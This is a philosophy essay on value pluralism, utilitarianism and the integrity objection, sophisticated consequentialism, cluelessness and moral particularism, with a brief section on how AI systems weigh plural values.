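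A successful money pump would show that Ann needs complete preferences to choose well over time, not that the betterness ranking is complete. She could complete her preferences by picking a weight and sticking to it, and the careers themselves might still be incommensurable. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes two readings of a similar case, a choice between playing the clarinet and practising law. If a person judges neither option better, she may have a gap in her preferences, or it may be indeterminate what she prefers.

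### Machines that choose between goods

People who design artificial agents have recently taken up this dispute, because most such systems choose by maximising a number. Wang describes a simulation of policies for allocating donated livers. One policy ranks every patient by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The size of the penalty determines how equal access across regions is weighed against the risks of transport, so whoever sets it has compared the two in advance.

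Engineers can avoid setting weights by listing the *Pareto-optimal* options, those that no alternative improves on in one respect without doing worse in another. But Wang points out that this list does not identify hard choices. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake, yet nobody finds it hard to choose between them. Wang proposes giving an agent several reward functions with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the functions rank the options differently. These functions are like the set of utility functions in the career example. Wang has not tested whether the proposal would work in practice.

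In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how to learn what someone values from her choices between pairs of options. They distinguish conflict from indifference. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit her mother or a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides. If the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, she has almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

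Their model keeps a separate score for the reasons on each side. A person is indifferent if the total of the two scores is very small. She is conflicted if the total is large but the difference between the scores is small relative to it. With both thresholds at 0.25, scores of 0.45 and 0.4 indicate conflict, because the total is 0.85 and the difference, 0.05, is less than a quarter of that. Raising the higher score to 0.5 still leaves her conflicted, as in the small-improvement argument. Scores of 0.01 and 0.01 indicate indifference. A method that recorded only the difference would treat this case and the first as nearly the same.

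Some evidence suggests that people experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, and one said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Their hesitation could mean that the options were incommensurable or only that they were hard to assess. In simulations, forcing conflicted or indifferent people to choose distorted the estimates of their priorities by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, but the resulting decisions were on average only slightly worse.

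Most research on aligning AI with human values does not address any of this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. They conclude that this framework commits researchers to monism, among other things. But pluralists can have utility functions too. Using one assumes that any two options can be compared, which does not require believing in a single good. The people who classified the papers agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, which suggests that a paper's methods reveal little about this.

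### Does pluralism rule out a utility function?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This follows if some options are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be ranked against each other, because a utility function can represent only a complete ranking. It does not follow from there being several goods, or even from their having no common unit, as the point about plurality showed.

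Even then, a single function can guide someone to acceptable choices without being a correct account of value. Suppose Ann always uses the weight 0.5. She will never choose a career that is worse than an available alternative, because a career that is better at every acceptable weight is also better at 0.5. But the values she assigns are still inaccurate, because they make law and philosophy equally good and better-paid law better than both.

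Spizzirri accepts that a theory can represent plural values without a single scale, but argues that the difficulty returns for anyone who has to act, who must then use an implicit weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person to judge. Spizzirri thinks an arbitrary pick abandons the aim of following human values. But if neither career is better, neither fits Ann's values better, so an arbitrary pick does not go against them.

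Picking seems less satisfactory when a lot is at stake. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, and it would be strange for him to toss a coin. Wang suggests that he might instead deliberate, refining what he values until he prefers one option. A set of weights can correctly represent his situation, but it cannot help him deliberate, because every weight in the set counts as equally acceptable.

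## Whether a person can live by utilitarianism

Sartre's student had no formula to settle his choice. Some critics think a utilitarian formula would have made things worse for him, because people who decide everything by total well-being lose touch with what makes their own lives worth living. Bernard Williams made the best-known case for this view in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973); J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism in the other half. For most of his essay, Williams assumes that we can measure well-being and add it up, so his main argument doesn't depend on the problems with doing either. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, finds in this essay three of the influential objections that have led most philosophers to reject utilitarianism.

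### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will push the research faster.

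Jim is on a botanical expedition when he walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have lined up twenty inhabitants and are about to shoot them as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he accepts, the captain will free the other nineteen. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no way to overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

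According to Williams, a utilitarian has to say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thinks this is wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He objects that a utilitarian finds the answer in Jim's case obvious, and reaches it without giving any weight to the fact that Jim himself would be killing someone.

Williams traces this to what he calls *negative responsibility*. Consequentialists judge an act by the outcomes it leads to, so for them it makes no difference in itself whether Jim or Pedro does the killing. On this view, Jim is just as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes. Williams grants that if Jim refuses, the victims' relatives can truthfully tell him he could have prevented the killings. But he denies that Jim would be *making* Pedro shoot, because Pedro has aims of his own and a refusal only leaves him free to carry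 them out. A consequentialist who gives each person a separate ranking of outcomes could give Jim's own killings extra weight in Jim's ranking, but a utilitarian uses the same ranking for everyone.

A utilitarian might try to justify George's refusal by counting how wretched he would feel in the job. Williams thinks this fails. George would feel wretched because he believed he was doing wrong, and if taking the job is otherwise best, a utilitarian has to say that his belief is mistaken. Williams then asks whether feelings that rest on a mistake should count. He imagines a harmless minority whom a prejudiced majority can't bear to have around. If the majority's discomfort counts in full, driving the minority out may produce the highest total. A utilitarian can avoid that result by discounting feelings that are irrational by her standards, much as Harsanyi discounted malice, but then she has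 to discount George's feelings too, or she can count both and accept the risk to the minority.

Williams doesn't fully explain why the two cases differ. He suggests asking how far our objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed. In Jim's case, one can agree with the utilitarian without adding anything up, because if Jim picks his victim at random, each captive's chance of being shot falls from certainty to one in twenty, and the captives are all asking him to do it.

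George's case seems less clear than Williams makes it. If George opposes these weapons because of what they do to people, his own reason counts in favour of taking the job, since he would slow the research. To refuse consistently, he has to care about not making the weapons himself, not only about how many weapons there are. Many people do care about that, but a utilitarian will ask why it should matter more than the people the weapons might kill. Williams admitted that his examples were schematic. In a later remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he said he used them to show how little room a theory leaves for anyone's actual experience.

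### The integrity argument

By "integrity" Williams means something closer to wholeness than to honesty. A person has it when her actions come from her own convictions. He distinguishes mere tastes from what he calls commitments, which may be to a person, a cause, a career or an institution. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. People become happy mainly by pursuing things other than happiness, so even a utilitarian should want them to have projects of their own.
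2. Some of these projects are commitments, which a person takes seriously as what her life is about.
3. Someone who decides as a utilitarian has to treat her own commitment as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and give it up whenever the total would be higher without it.
4. The total depends on what other people want and do. So other people's projects, including vicious ones like Pedro's, can require her to abandon hers at any time.
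5. A person who sees her commitment as a dispensable source of satisfaction is no longer acting from it as a commitment.
6. So deciding as a utilitarian cuts a person off from her own convictions, and it is absurd to demand this of her.

Including George's pain at giving up his commitment in the total doesn't help the utilitarian. Williams argues that once George sees his opposition to the weapons as a source of discomfort to be weighed, he has already stopped treating it as a conviction.

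The fifth step needs care because a commitment can be genuine without always taking priority. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, points out that a man can be committed to his wife and to his child, each for their own sake, although at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. So George could sincerely oppose the weapons and still think that something might outweigh his opposition. Williams can answer that the man weighs his wife's needs against his child's, whereas the utilitarian in the third step weighs only amounts of satisfaction. The argument therefore depends on whether a utilitarian has to think about her own commitments this way.

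The content of the commitment also matters. Railton notes that people often form their deepest projects when young, in a particular family or class, and lose some autonomy if they never question those projects. He adds that women's demands for equality disrupted the life projects of many men. Hardly anyone would call it absurd to expect those men to adjust. Williams's verdict on George therefore also depends on the judgement that opposing chemical weapons is worth building a life around, which the integrity argument doesn't establish.

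### The rescued wife and the hospital visit

In 1976 Williams described a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only thought would be that she was his wife.

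Nobody in this case has to give up a commitment. The man does what he wants to do and what nearly everyone thinks he may do, but something is still wrong with how he reached his decision. The case also counts against more theories than George's case does, because a Kantian who stops to check that his principle would be acceptable for everyone has had the extra thought too.

In Michael Stocker's example from the same year, you are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and lonely, when your friend Smith visits. You thank him warmly for travelling across town. He replies that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks will be best. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it literally and didn't come because of you.

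The rescued wife survives whatever her husband was thinking, but Smith's way of thinking destroys part of the good he is trying to produce, because being a friend partly consists in doing things for the other person's sake. Stocker (1976) generalises the point in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, claiming that nobody can be motivated by what modern ethical theories call valuable and also achieve it, so we must either split our motives from our values or live without much that is good. If friendship makes people better off, a world full of people like Smith has less total well-being, so a utilitarian can't dismiss the problem as a concern about purity of motive.

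*Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement* (Barry 2016) interprets Stocker's objection as a charge of self-effacement. A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should not be motivated by it. Philosophers have often taken the charge as a reason to prefer virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like. But Simon Keller has argued that virtue ethics has the same problem. For the person being visited, a visitor who says he came because a generous person would have come is no better than Smith.

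*The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes two replies. The first, which is close to Chappell's reply about containers, is that a utilitarian can care about each person directly, so Smith can visit you for your own sake. But this Smith would have visited a stranger just as readily if the stranger were slightly lonelier, and most of us expect more than that from a friend. The second reply, Railton's, allows people to keep their favourites.

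### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Railton distinguishes two views. *Subjective* consequentialism holds that whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it. *Objective* consequentialism holds that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person decides. On the objective view, doing the most good is the standard of right action, but not necessarily a guide for making decisions. Railton counts knowledge, friendship and autonomy as basic goods alongside happiness, but a utilitarian can use his argument and count only well-being.

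A *sophisticated* consequentialist, in Railton's terms, aims to lead the life that does the most good, without being attached to any particular way of deciding. Often she will do better by not calculating. A tightrope walker shouldn't reflect on the value of concentrating, and a timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will talk himself out of it. Railton also describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. His coach tells him to become absorbed in the play itself, and when he does, he wins more. He now loves the game for its own sake and isn't deceiving himself about that, though he would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't worked.

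Railton's main example is Juan, who looks after his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like theirs, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He ordinarily acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to change his life if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

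Juan and Linda work in different places and see each other every other week. One week she sounds low, and he makes an extra trip to be with her. For the price of the ticket, a charity could have dug a well in a village suffering from drought. Suppose Juan knows the well would have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness. Railton says Juan then acts wrongly. But he also says Juan may have exactly the character he ought to have, because a less devoted man might become cynical and do less good over his life.

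Suppose Juan's life does 100 units of good, and his extra trips together do 10 units less good than the wells would have done. A more detached Juan would pay for the wells but do only 90 units of good. A life with both the devotion and the wells would do 110, and Juan could send the money on any one occasion if he tried. But no character he could have would lead him to send it every time while staying so devoted. So he should keep the character he has, though each extra trip is wrong.

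This answers the third step of the integrity argument, since Juan doesn't treat his marriage as one source of satisfaction among many. But "wrong" becomes a much weaker word, because Juan can act wrongly and still have no reason to become a different person, and nobody has to blame him. Railton accepts this, saying that an act can have merit even if a better one was available.

Juan's willingness to change causes a different problem. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that what makes a relationship a friendship depends partly on the conditions under which a person would continue it, and not only on his day-to-day motives. They locate the trouble with a consequentialist friend in those conditions. Railton answers that every commitment depends on something. Most people would leave a friend who turned out to be cruel, and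 we don't conclude that they were never friends. However, cruelty is a fact about the friend. If Juan would leave Linda because he could do slightly more good with the same hours elsewhere, she could behave perfectly and still lose him. Railton can say that a man so ready to leave would probably do less good overall, so Juan should not be that man. That makes the marriage safer, but only by making Juan less responsive to the theory.

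### The few who know the theory

Williams had already argued against this kind of defence in 1973, because Smart and, before him, Sidgwick had said that a utilitarian needn't always think like one. He agreed that utilitarians had good reasons not to. For example, a person who will always commit a lesser evil to prevent a greater one is easy to exploit, since an opponent who knows this can keep threatening something worse. People who firmly refuse to act on such calculations may limit the conflict. But Williams thought that if utilitarians accept enough arguments like this, utilitarianism has to "usher itself from the scene". All that would remain is the demand that people think in whatever way is best, which he thought should no longer be called utilitarianism. He left it to his readers to decide whether this would make utilitarianism unacceptable or show "merely that no one ought to accept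 it".

Railton takes the second option. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks consequentialism would still be true, just as a grim prognosis can be true even if believing it would make the patient worse. Williams would deny the parallel. A prognosis describes a disease whether or not anyone acts on it. He thought utilitarians had a distinctive interest in which acts are right only when someone had to decide what to do.

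Williams's political objection is about who would keep the theory in mind, since somebody has to find out which habits of thought do the most good and encourage them. Smart had proposed praising and blaming people according to the effects of doing so, whether or not they deserved it. Williams pointed out that blame tends to work only when people think it is fair, so those who blame for the sake of the effects have to hide what they are doing. If a few people govern on utilitarian principles while everyone else lives by ordinary morality, those few have to manipulate everyone else and will probably need to coerce them too. Williams compared such rulers to colonial administrators who govern through local customs they don't share.

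Sidgwick had accepted something close to this. He thought that an act might be right only if it stayed secret, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Juan's situation is different, because he knows the theory he lives by and can explain it to Linda. Still, Railton denies that a true ethical theory must be one that people could always teach openly. He says this requirement begs the question, because it exempts one kind of act, the teaching of theories, from judgement by consequences. He adds that any way of deciding could lead to manipulation in some circumstances. For example, a different demon might increase manipulation in the world the more closely people followed Kant.

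Railton seems right that a theory could be true even if teaching it did harm. But Williams can make his political point without denying this. Rulers who deceive people whenever they think it does good lose the chance to be corrected by the people they deceive. A utilitarian can oppose secrecy because of this danger, and in the world as it is she probably should. She has to admit, though, that she would support the deception if it really did more good than harm.

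### Guidance from a theory that recommends against its own use

Whether such a theory passes the guidance test depends on how completely people have to stop using it. Juan can use his when he chooses a career, or when a friend asks whether his marriage has made him blind to other people's needs, but he doesn't use it on a Friday evening with Linda. The theory still guides him, though not at every moment, much as a training plan can shape every race a runner enters without her thinking about it on the track.

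In the demon's world, people could use consequentialism once, to decide to forget it. After that, the theory would fail the guidance test entirely, and they would need some other account of how to live. Its verdicts could still be correct, and it could still explain them.

Juan needs one too, to a lesser degree. To live as Railton describes, he has to know which loyalties and habits do the most good, and when to stop and reconsider them. Railton calls this an empirical question and admits it isn't easy. He advises people who want a happy life to look at those like themselves who seem happiest and try to become more like them. That is sensible, but it takes good judgement about people, which the theory doesn't provide. The facts are also much harder to find than for a single act, because they include everything a person's character would lead them to do.

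### Consequences nobody can know

James Lenman argued in 2000 that even the consequences of single acts are almost entirely hidden from us. A child conceived a moment later would probably have been a different child, so anything that disturbs people's schedules changes who is born. Those people then change who else is born, and the effects spread for as long as there are people. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

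If an act is right only when it has the best actual outcome, nobody can tell whether the bandit did right. The theory may still be a standard of right action, but it is useless as a guide. Choosing a character instead of an act doesn't help, because the effects of a character spread in the same way.

One reply is to judge acts by their expected value. Railton says that he could have made virtually the same argument in those terms. Suppose helping a stranger does 1 unit of good that we can foresee, and that its remote effects, compared with those of not helping, are equally likely to be a million units better or a million units worse. The expected advantage of helping is

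1 + ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000,000 = 1.

The remote effects cancel out, so the choice depends on the foreseeable good, even though helping is no more likely than not to have the better actual outcome.

Lenman doubts that we may treat the two possibilities as equally likely just because we have no evidence either way. Even if we may, he thinks the remaining reason is too weak. He compares it to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all we know about their effects is that one of them will break a dog's leg. Sparing the dog is a reason to choose the other plan, but it would be strange to feel confident in a choice based on it. A utilitarian can reply that a small reason is enough when everything else is balanced, and that saving a stranger's life is small only in comparison with the whole future.

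In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of case. Any distant disaster that might follow from helping someone across a road is just as likely to follow from not helping, which is a good reason to treat the remote effects as cancelling out. She thinks the problem is more serious when we have evidence pointing in different directions. Giving people bed nets to prevent malaria saves children's lives. It may also increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. Either change could affect wages, politics and the environment for generations, and people disagree about whether a larger population is better.

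These considerations don't mirror one another, so we can't assume that they cancel, and we have no good way to put exact probabilities on them. Suppose the foreseeable benefit is 100 units, and reasonable estimates of the expected remote effects run from −500 to +500. The total could then be anywhere from −400 to +600. As with the weights for comparing careers, some acceptable estimates favour the nets and others don't, so expected value doesn't settle the choice. A utilitarian can pick one estimate, but her choice then depends on which estimate she picked.

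Anyone who thinks we have a duty to help others faces some version of this problem, since she also needs to know whether the nets help. But someone who thinks that promises bind her, or that she owes more to the people in front of her, still has reasons to act on when she can't predict the effects. For a utilitarian, those considerations matter only through their effects, and the unknown effects count as much as the known ones.

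## Whether good judgement can be stated as rules

Someone who thinks that promises are binding still has to know when to break one. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe how our judgement of a broken promise can change as we learn more. We learn that someone broke a promise, and think he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and decide that he acted rightly. When we find out that many more people died because he broke it, we again think he acted wrongly.

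A person with good judgement can handle such cases without looking anything up, but could anyone write down what she knows? A moral outlook is codifiable if a finite set of rules, applied mechanically, would give the right verdict in every case. People who deny that morality is codifiable may mean that nobody could write rules that a person could use. Or they may mean that right acts follow no pattern at all, which is a much stronger claim and needs a different argument.

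### McDowell's kind person

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts from what a kind person knows. Other people can rely on her to act kindly when the situation calls for it. She does so because she sees what the situation requires, not from blind instinct like a lioness defending her cubs. She may think of the kind act only as "the thing to do" and never use the word "kind". McDowell calls her ability to see what is required a reliable sensitivity, something like a power of perception, and he counts what she sees through it as knowledge.

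A kind person's sensitivity has to cover more than other people's feelings. Suppose a teacher could spare one pupil's feelings by giving him a prize that another pupil won. If kindness never leads to wrong action, a kind teacher must also notice the winner's right to the prize and see that it matters more here. McDowell concludes that kindness, fairness and the other virtues are aspects of a single ability to recognise what a situation requires, rather than separate skills.

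It is tempting to explain this ability by supposing that the kind person knows a rule and combines it with a fact. The rule might be that one should comfort friends in trouble, and the fact that this friend is in trouble. The verdict then follows by deduction. McDowell's argument against this picture runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person reliably knows what to do in situations that call for kindness.
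2. If her knowledge consisted of rules, someone could in principle write them down, and mechanically applying them to the facts would yield her verdicts.
3. However subtle the written rules were, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind about anything.
4. So her knowledge does not consist of rules.
5. People can apply a concept consistently and rationally without having a rule that anyone could state.
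6. So her verdicts need not be arbitrary, and they can still be knowledge.

McDowell supports the fifth step with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and cannot be brought to see his mistake. The numbers up to 1000 fit both this continuation and the correct one, and so does a pupil's saying that he is adding 2 each time. This evidence therefore doesn't show that a pupil who goes on correctly has a mechanism in his mind that produces each number in turn, as we tend to think.

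McDowell thinks teachers are right to be confident that pupils will write 1002. In his view, that confidence rests on the ways of responding that human beings share, including a sense of what is similar to what, and a hidden mental mechanism adds nothing to it. Even someone who follows an explicit rule in arithmetic relies on this shared sense. McDowell therefore sees no reason to distrust it in ethics, where people who run out of arguments can only say "But don't you see?"

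The argument depends mainly on its third step, which the pupil's case does not support. "Add 2" is a rule, and a simple machine can apply it indefinitely. The case shows at most that moral judgement could be rational without a code. McDowell offers little argument that there is no code. He says that codification should seem quite implausible to "an unprejudiced eye", and he cites Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

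McDowell gives more support for the view that good judgement can't be stated as rules when he discusses conflicts between concerns. Someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. Her concern for her friends explains what she did, but on another evening a different concern might rightly come first. A code would have to rank her concerns in advance for every type of situation, which McDowell thinks nobody can do. On his account, she sees one fact about the situation as the one that matters, so she doesn't consult a ranking.

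This makes the third step plausible but doesn't prove it, because, as with lists of goods, the failure of every code so far doesn't show that the next one must fail. A utilitarian will ask why it matters that a verdict *strikes* someone as wrong. Her own code can be stated in one line, and she already knows that many people dislike what it implies about George and his laboratory. McDowell assumes that the kind person's verdicts are correct, so he can't use them against a utilitarian who thinks some of them are mistaken.

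Sticking rigidly to a rule doesn't always look wrong. In *Virtues and rules*, Chappell (not the Chappell who wrote *Value Receptacles*) gives the example of the Roman general Regulus. His Carthaginian captors made him swear to persuade the Senate to accept a treaty or return to die, then sent him to Rome with the proposal. He didn't try to persuade anyone, went back as he had sworn, and was tortured to death. Most commentators have admired him for it. A man who insists on paying a library fine that nobody wants from him looks silly. Both men follow a rule without exception, so that can't explain the difference.

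### Dancy's holism

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, gives a more specific reason to doubt moral principles. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, or make no difference to it. Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. Its opponents, the atomists, hold that a feature that counts in favour of one act counts in favour of every act that has it.

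The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism about reasons with a funny remark. Normally, the remark's humour is a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it, and could sometimes be a reason to keep quiet. An audience that will appreciate the joke allows its humour to count as a reason, and an unduly gloomy mood makes that reason stronger.

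The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses the example of lying, which normally counts against an act. In a game of bluff, where everyone has agreed to the rules, it may count in favour because it makes the game exciting. Enjoyment can also count for or against an act. If someone would enjoy an evening out, that is a reason for her to go, but if she would enjoy humiliating a colleague, her enjoyment seems to make the act worse.

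Atomists can reply that even in the game lying counts slightly against the act, but the players' harmless fun outweighs it. They can also describe the reason more fully, so that what counts in favour of an act is *non-sadistic* enjoyment. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity explains why this fuller description is hard to finish. It would also have to exclude malice that isn't sadistic, the enjoyment of watching harm without wishing it on anyone, and the enjoyment of destruction that harms nobody. The only short way to cover all these cases is to say that *morally permissible* enjoyment counts in favour, which doesn't help someone who is trying to find out what is permissible.

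Roger Crisp proposed that the features which always count the same way, for or against an act, are the ones we name with words for virtues and vices. On his view, lying may be innocent in a game, but dishonesty always counts against an act. Particularists answer that a spy can be too honest, and that an officer preparing recruits for battle may be cruel to be kind. These phrases are not very good evidence, since the officer might just as well be harsh without being cruel. Chappell finds the standard examples of reversal unconvincing in general, and points out that the fact that an act would involve torturing a baby never counts in its favour. So holism seems true of some features, such as being funny or enjoyable, but doubtful as a claim about all of them.

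Even if holism were true of every feature, it would not rule out principles. Cullity separates the claim that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another from the claim that no finite set of principles gives the right verdicts, and he finds philosophers who accept either one without the other. Richard Holton, in the same exchange, makes the point with a compost heap, whose worms do best at a certain level of acidity. The same alkaline material helps a heap that is too acid and harms one that is already too alkaline.

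We can still write a simple rule for the heap, even though the value of lime depends entirely on context. Let *h* be how far the heap is from the ideal level, negative if it is too acid and positive if it is too alkaline, and let *m* be the change the new material makes. Adding the material is good exactly when *h* + *m* is closer to zero than *h* is. Lime that makes a change of +2 improves a heap at −3 by moving it to −1, but harms a heap at +1 by moving it to +3.

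Ethics could be like this. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if pursuing that happiness is consistent with Kant's supreme principle of morality, and otherwise doesn't count at all. That view is holist, yet Kant defends moral principles. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principle that fitted every case would be a "cosmic accident". But the rule for the heap is not an accident, since it follows from what worms need.

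Holism leads to particularism only if the facts that can change a verdict never run out. A principle against killing needs an exception for self-defence, the amended principle needs another for a defender who uses far more force than he needs, and perhaps this continues without end. Holton regards this as the real argument for particularism. But after a few amendments, nobody can tell whether the list of exceptions is nearly complete.

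Particularists also have a difficulty. Selim Berker argued in 2007 that they deny that the way reasons in a case combine to produce a verdict can be finitely stated, yet they still say that a feature "counts in favour" of an act. In the rule for the heap, we know what it means for lime to count in favour because we know how it combines with everything else. Without some account of how reasons combine, Berker thinks, "counting in favour" is a metaphor that nobody can explain.

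### The argument that there must be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith give the strongest reply to particularism, because it doesn't depend on defending any particular principle. They argue that people could not have learned to use moral words unless right acts had something in common:

1. If two acts and their circumstances are alike in every non-moral respect, they are alike morally. So there is a list, perhaps an endless one, of the non-moral descriptions that right acts can have.
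2. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, and can then apply it correctly to acts they have never come across before.
3. They could do this only if the acts on the list had some non-moral pattern in common that learners can pick up.
4. So right acts share a non-moral pattern, and a statement connecting the pattern with rightness is a moral principle.

McDowell cannot reject the second step, because his kind person's ability consists in getting new cases right. On the third step, he comments on how pupils learn. They are given a few examples, with some talk about why each is the thing to do, and it is remarkable that they then get new cases right. But McDowell thinks it would be at least as remarkable if they had guessed, from the same examples, a universal formula that none of their teachers can state.

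Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow the pattern to be complicated. Wittgenstein said that games have no single feature in common and are linked by overlapping similarities, as members of a family are. Suppose one game resembles a second because both are competitive, and the second resembles a third because both use cards. Then all three have the feature of being competitive *or* using cards. A list of alternatives like this could be very long and still be a pattern.

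They also think that our consistent use of a moral word like "right" would be inexplicable if right acts had nothing non-moral in common. If two things are alike in non-moral ways, we expect someone who judges them differently to give a reason. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles.

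Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, answers that people can learn a word without picking up anything that all its instances share. He offers several ways in which this might happen:

1. Prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds and judge other cases by how well they match.
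2. Defaults. Someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Perhaps knowing a concept means knowing such assumptions and when to drop them.
3. Shared responses. In China, an elderly man who dresses in bright clothes and dances for his aged parents shows filial piety. A foreigner might watch him several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not understand why this is piety. On McDowell's view, what unites the cases may be how people in a community respond to them.

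Tsu adds that people have limited minds, so they can learn a pattern only if it is fairly short and clear, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". People also use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Whether the two count as similar depends on what we measure. Tsu thinks his opponents need to say which similarities matter before they can claim that right acts must be similar.

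These replies weaken the third step, but they don't favour particularism as much as Tsu suggests. Prototypes can be stated as a rule. Suppose something counts as a bird if it has at least three of four features: feathers, wings, a beak and the ability to fly. A penguin has three and a bat has two. No single feature is required, but a machine could apply the test. For jade, the rule is just a complete list of what the word covers, "jadeite or nephrite". Tsu calls such a list trivial, and it doesn't explain why one word covers both minerals. But it would still sort stones correctly, and a finite list that sorted acts correctly would meet the definition of a code.

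The appeal to shared responses is harder to turn into a rule. It suggests that a learner has to acquire a community's way of seeing things, and that a non-moral description of the acts may leave out what unites them. McDowell needs to claim only that the acts need not share a non-moral feature, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that they must. Tsu seems right on that point. Jackson, Pettit and Smith have made it likely that ordinary moral judgements are orderly enough to learn, but they haven't shown that the order comes from a principle about the acts themselves.

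Holton compares ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms entails all the truths of elementary arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary or that children can't learn it. So a subject can be learnable even if no finite set of principles captures all its truths. But people who learn arithmetic can't settle every question in it either. If ethics is like arithmetic in this respect, we should expect some moral questions that even the best judges can't answer.

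### Principles that allow exceptions

Many philosophers accept that no code decides every case and still think that principles do real work. W. D. Ross took this view in 1930. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out the duties on Ross's list:

- fidelity, such as keeping promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for what others have done
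- justice
- beneficence, or doing good to others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not harming others

Each of these duties always carries some weight, though another duty can outweigh it. Philosophers call such duties *pro tanto* ("to that extent"). If someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a car accident on the way, her promise is still a reason to go to lunch, but her duty to help is a stronger reason to stop. Because the promise still counts when she stops, she owes her friend an apology.

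Ross's list is finite and explains a good deal, but it is not a code, because deciding which duty is weightier takes judgement. Critics complain that weighing duties by intuition is arbitrary. One remedy is to give some duties strict priority over others. In medical ethics, for example, H. Tristram Engelhardt placed respect for autonomy above beneficence. A strict ranking can be applied mechanically, but this one would forbid the slightest interference with someone's choices, even to prevent a disaster. Ross thought that the duty not to harm is generally more stringent than the duty to help, which is much easier to accept because it is only a generalisation.

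A holist will object that Ross's duties don't always count, since a promise to help with a murder seems to give no reason at all to help. Someone who agrees can still keep the principle by adding a hedge, so that promises bind unless something cancels them. The worry is that this means only that promises bind except when they don't, which is true but useless. Defenders of hedged principles try in different ways to give the hedge some content.

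Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whose 2006 book defends principles, argue that good judgement would be impossible unless the hedges could be spelled out. They assume that a wise person handles new situations reliably. They think she can do that only if a finite number of features can serve as reasons, and a finite number of conditions can enable or cancel those reasons in regular ways. She would then have at least an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles, though she need not use them as premises when she reasons. The argument depends on this assumption about wisdom, and some critics reply that even very wise people might go wrong in an utterly novel situation, and that a more modest kind of wisdom needs no exceptionless principles.

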